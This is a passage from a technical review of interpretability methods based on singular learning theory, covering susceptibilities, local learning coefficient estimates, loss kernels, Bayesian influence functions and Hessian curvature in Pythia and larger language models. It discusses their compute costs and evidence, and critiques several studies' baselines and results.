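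The cost grows quickly because larger models have more weights and more components. If it is proportional to both, Baker and colleagues' $5,000 becomes about $160,000 for Pythia-12B, which has 1,440 heads, and $3.3 million for a 70-billion-parameter model with 5,120 heads. These figures are probably a little too high, since the cost rose more slowly than the number of weights between the two models Baker and colleagues measured. They say that there are no practical obstacles up to 10 billion parameters and that the costs are not prohibitive. That seems fair for a well-funded laboratory studying one checkpoint, but less so for someone following a large model through training.

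They also point out that, apart from the sampling, the computation grows in the same way as it does for finding circuits by ablation, which also requires forward passes for every component. But a susceptibility requires hundreds of altered networks per component, compared with one for an ablation.

Using fewer components saves compute. Baker and colleagues mention preliminary signs that a subset of the heads is enough. The reward-model study used no components at all, so it needed only one set of chains for the whole network.

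### Local learning coefficients up to 6.9 billion parameters

An LLC estimate for a whole network also needs only one set of chains. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, so compute is not the problem here.

Checking the accuracy of the estimates is harder, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with how much they could compress the model, which is easier to measure. Their main compression method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to the nearest of a fixed number of evenly spaced values.

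The LLC should be related to quantisation because both depend on how much room there is around the trained weights. Rounding with a spacing of $h$ divides the space of $d$ weights into cells of volume $h^d$. The region where the loss rises by less than $\epsilon$ has a volume of about $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC. If a cell has to be no larger than this region, the number of bits needed per weight is about

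$$b = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

In a regular model, where $\lambda = d/2$, dividing the tolerance by four costs one extra bit per weight. If the LLC is half as large, it costs half a bit. (The argument is informal, since a cell can have the right volume and still stick out of the region.)

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Within each model, this number grew almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). They take this as independent evidence that the estimates capture something meaningful about large models.

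I think the check is weaker than the $R^2$ suggests.

Both the LLC and the required number of values rise steadily during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. A stricter test would compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia-1B.

The formula predicts that the number of bits grows linearly with the LLC, so the number of values should grow exponentially. Urdshals and colleagues describe a linear relation with bits in their introduction but with the number of values in their results. It is unclear which relation the data support, because the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The theory also describes very small tolerances, whereas a tolerance of 0.5 in the loss allows a serious decline for a language model. Other tolerances gave similar curves, however.

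Curvature might explain the result equally well. Rounding changes every weight slightly, which raises the loss more in a network whose loss landscape is sharply curved, whatever the shape of its flat directions. Comparing the number of values with the Fisher information at the same checkpoints would show whether the LLC explains anything that curvature does not.

The results were less clear for the other kinds of compression. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but for Pythia-6.9B the relation flattened out late in training. When they added the same amount of noise to every weight, the relation was more complicated, probably because the weights' typical size changes during training.

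The sampler's settings also make it hard to compare models of different sizes. The step size fell from 0.001 for Pythia-14M to 0.000003 for Pythia-6.9B, and the chains shortened from 200 steps to 100. With plain SGLD and the published $\gamma$ of 300, the draws for the largest model would reach about 9% of the intended variance in a flat direction. The actual runs used a preconditioner that enlarges steps where gradients are small, so the true figure is probably higher. Urdshals and colleagues list sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations.

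For susceptibilities, there is even less evidence about noise in large models. *Towards Spectroscopy* makes its comparison with random noise only on Pythia-14M. Discouragingly, Ji and colleagues found that standard LLC settings move the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their own size. Repeating the Pythia-1.4B run with new chains to check whether the same tokens cluster together would take a lot of compute, but it could be done for a few dozen components.

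### Clusters in six Pythia models

*Towards Spectroscopy* ran the same cluster search on six models, using the same 13 parts of the Pile. If susceptibilities reveal what a model has learned, one might expect larger models to have more clusters.

| Model | Components | Clusters | $n\beta$ | Steps between draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 510 | 3 | 55 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 358 | 3 | 120 |
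| Pythia-70M | 56 | 254 | 3 | 200 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 311 | 3 | 140 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 241 | 10 | 160 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 249 | 10 | 160 |

The component counts are consistent with one component for each attention head and MLP layer, plus two more. Those two are probably the weights that convert tokens into vectors and the weights that convert vectors into predictions.

The number of clusters halves between 14 million and 70 million parameters and then stays roughly level. The researchers say that almost all the clusters in larger models match recognisable patterns, but that most of these patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. So the search did not find richer structure in larger models, even though Pythia-1.4B is a far better language model.

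They suggest three possible reasons. One is that sampling gets harder with more weights. This is plausible but doesn't fit the counts very well, since they don't decline further between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

Another possible explanation is that distances become noisier when each token has more susceptibilities. With 410 numbers per token instead of 32, small errors in many of them could hide a real difference in a few. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 components and the larger model has 104 fewer clusters. Repeating the search for Pythia-1.4B with 32 randomly chosen components would test this explanation.

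The most hopeful explanation is that larger models respond to more patterns at once. Each token's susceptibility vector would then mix many responses, and tokens that share one pattern would differ in others, so they would no longer form separate clusters. Noisy measurements would also blur the clusters, and we can't tell the two apart until someone tries to separate the mixtures with dictionary learning.

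The search's settings may also matter, since they might suit a larger model's neighbour graph less well. The number of clusters is also a crude measure, because even the random-noise run on Pythia-14M produced more clusters than three of the five larger models did.

*Towards Spectroscopy* also tested whether the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M are still clusters in the larger models. For each one, the researchers built a new neighbour graph from that model's susceptibilities and calculated the conductance of each original cluster in it, keeping the cluster's membership fixed. Random sets of tokens have a conductance of about 1, and the clusters' conductance was well below that in every model.

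This is good evidence that the clusters are not accidents of one sampling run, but random sets are a weak baseline. A random set of 976 tokens, the average size of a cluster, has only about 0.1% of its connections inside the set. Even a cluster with a poor conductance of 0.9 would have 80 times as many internal connections as chance predicts. Many clusters also consist of one repeated token, and a larger model would probably respond in related ways to 200 cases of "be" after "to". A better baseline would be a random set of the same tokens from other contexts.

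More importantly, the test can find only patterns that the small model responded to. If Pythia-1.4B had learned a thousand patterns that Pythia-14M could not, the result would be the same. Measuring the conductance of Pythia-1.4B's 249 clusters in Pythia-14M would be more informative. Any that are not also clusters in Pythia-14M would be candidates for structure that only the larger model has learned.

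### Comparing losses without choosing components

The number of components matters less if one compares tokens directly. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) let all the weights move together and calculate the covariance between the losses on every pair of examples. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, the network probably handles the two examples similarly. A single set of chains is enough, however many heads the model has. But for 780,000 tokens, the resulting matrix would have about 600 billion entries, compared with 25 million in the response matrix for Pythia-14M.

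Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97. If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. The covariances between addition and division examples were close to zero, and the examples formed two clusters, with a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

However, each task had its own input vocabulary. The vectors for the addition tokens affected only addition, so some of the weights were separate by design. The result confirms that the kernel can detect separate weights, but it doesn't show that the network developed separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

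The kernel was then applied to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 images. It separated animals from objects, and within the animals it grouped dogs, primates and birds, in line with the WordNet hierarchy of concepts. The network showed no coherent structure before training, and broad groups appeared before finer ones as training went on. This comparison with an untrained network, which is missing for the Pythia clusters, suggests that the groups reflect learning and not just similarities between the images.

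The kernel paper does not include a large language model, but Kreer and colleagues calculated a normalised version of the same quantity for tokens in Pythia-2.8B. The losses on "She" and the French "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". These relations involve meaning, unlike most of the clusters in Pythia-14M. They are selected examples, though, and a model's activations might well show the same relations with much less computation.

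An older method clusters tokens by the gradients of their losses and needs no sampling. Michaud and colleagues used it in 2023 to look for "quanta", the discrete units of skill that they proposed networks learn. Two tokens are similar if the same small change to the weights would improve both predictions. Gradient clustering is closely related to the loss kernel, which depends on the same gradients when the weights move by small random amounts. *Towards Spectroscopy* describes a similar relation to susceptibilities, which would hold formally if the loss landscape had no flat directions. Comparison with gradient clustering, another obvious baseline, would show how much sampling improves the clusters.

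Parameter decomposition instead aims to split the weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, most of which are unnecessary for any given input. For the arithmetic transformer, the ideal result would be two parts, one needed only for addition and the other only for division. The first versions, in 2025, worked on toy networks with known mechanisms. Susceptibilities measure components that the network's designers defined, such as heads, but a mechanism may be spread over several of these components. Parameter decomposition could remove this limitation.

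### Influence functions

The reward model remains the best evidence that susceptibilities can help with a practical task at scale. The task was a form of data attribution, which researchers have long done with influence functions. An influence function estimates how much a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more.

The classical influence function measures how the loss on a test example changes when a training example is given more weight in the training loss. Suppose a network has one parameter $v$ with a trained value of 0, where the training loss has a second derivative of 600. At that value, the loss on the training example has a slope of 2 and the loss on the test example has a slope of 3. Giving the training example one extra unit of weight moves the best value of $v$ by $-2/600$, so the test loss changes by $3\times(-2/600) = -0.01$.

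The Bayesian version gives the same answer here. It is, up to a constant factor, a susceptibility with the test loss as its observable. The posterior variance of $v$ is $1/600$, so the covariance of $2v$ and $3v$ is $6/600 = 0.01$, and the answer is minus this covariance, $-0.01$.

The two versions differ when the landscape is more complicated. If the second derivative is zero, the classical formula divides by zero. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant to every second derivative, and the $\gamma$ term in the local posterior has the same effect. With $\gamma = 300$, the influence through a flat direction would be $-6/300 = -0.02$, compared with $-6/900 \approx -0.007$ through the steep one. Flat directions can therefore dominate, and their contribution depends entirely on a constant the researcher chooses.

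One can't calculate the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, for a large model. EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time and represents each layer's part by much smaller matrices. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this weight-space method on models with tens of billions of parameters, a scale that susceptibilities have not reached.

Kreer and colleagues compared the speed of Bayesian influence functions and EK-FAC on Pythia models. They measured the influence of 400 training sequences on the tokens of 18 completions, using 2,000 draws for the Bayesian method. On the largest models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory.

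Which method is faster depends heavily on the task. EK-FAC needs a large initial computation, which grows with the cube of a layer's width, and then has to process each token separately. The Bayesian version needs no initial computation and gives the influence between all pairs of tokens at once. EK-FAC would do better for many queries about whole sequences, because it can reuse its initial computation. It was also about five times faster in the experiments on a small image classifier.

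Kreer and colleagues found little difference in accuracy when they retrained the image classifier. The Bayesian version was slightly better with few training examples and slightly worse with many, though the second difference was within the margin of error.

They also ran the only retraining test on a language model, fine-tuning Pythia-14M on different data, and the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Retraining the larger Pythia models would have taken too much compute, so they compared only how much compute the methods used. The Bayesian method is fastest on these larger models, but nobody has measured its accuracy on them.

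### Curvature at 120 billion parameters

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, studied the Hessian of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. The full matrix would have more than $10^{22}$ entries, but one can multiply it by a vector $v$ without ever writing it down:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\epsilon v) - \nabla L(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

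Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only two gradient computations. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such product on a batch of 80 texts took 22 seconds on eight GPUs. The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector and repeats this multiplication to build a small matrix, whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian. These measure the loss's curvature in the directions where it is highest and lowest.

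For the 120B model, Granziol and Juarev used ten repetitions, so at most ten values represent about 120 billion eigenvalues. *HessFormer* (2025) had earlier analysed a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also stopped at ten repetitions, because rounding errors beyond that point produced spurious copies of the same eigenvalue.

The spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. The theory of the LLC assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum, but for this data they are not. The data were short passages from Wikipedia, though, and OpenAI has not published its training data, so the model could still be close to a minimum for the text it was trained on. Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative.

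They also tested whether one can treat each layer separately, as EK-FAC does. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then by the same vector with every entry outside one layer set to zero, and compared the two results within that layer. If layers didn't interact, the results would be identical.

| Model | Relative error | Cosine between the two results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B, ordinary text | 0.94 | 0.31 |
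| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3B, after fine-tuning on code | 1.21 | 0.004 |

The Qwen result suggests strong interactions between layers. If the 28 layers are about equally large and their contributions are independent, a cosine of 0.31 means that each of the other 27 layers contributes about 60% as much as the layer itself, and that their combined contribution is about three times as large as the layer's own.

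The DeepSeek result is harder to believe. The result for one layer is part of the full result, and the other parts come from independent random numbers, so the relative error should rarely exceed 1. An error above 1 with a cosine near zero would be expected if numerical noise dominated both results. Their absolute difference was only 0.004, while Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of such products at about 0.01 in low-precision arithmetic.

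Because much of the curvature comes from layers acting together, the Qwen result is a greater concern for methods that move one component at a time than for influence estimates made with EK-FAC. It doesn't show that those estimates are poor. Influence functions use the gradients of particular examples, which may behave quite differently from random vectors, and EK-FAC did well in Kreer and colleagues' retraining tests.

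Fast Hessian products could also help to test susceptibilities in large models. When the pull towards the trained weights is much stronger than the effect of the loss, the curvature formula for a susceptibility reduces to

$$\chi \approx -\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(HD)$$

where $D$ is the Hessian of the difference between the new data's loss and the original loss. One can estimate the trace by drawing random vectors $v$ and averaging the dot product of $Hv$ and $Dv$. For a single component, $v$ is zero outside that component, and only the entries inside it count. This takes a few gradients per random vector instead of thousands of SGLD steps, so it would be affordable for whole datasets even on models much larger than Pythia-1.4B. If the results matched the sampled susceptibilities, the main obstacle to scaling the method would disappear, along with much of the reason for sampling.
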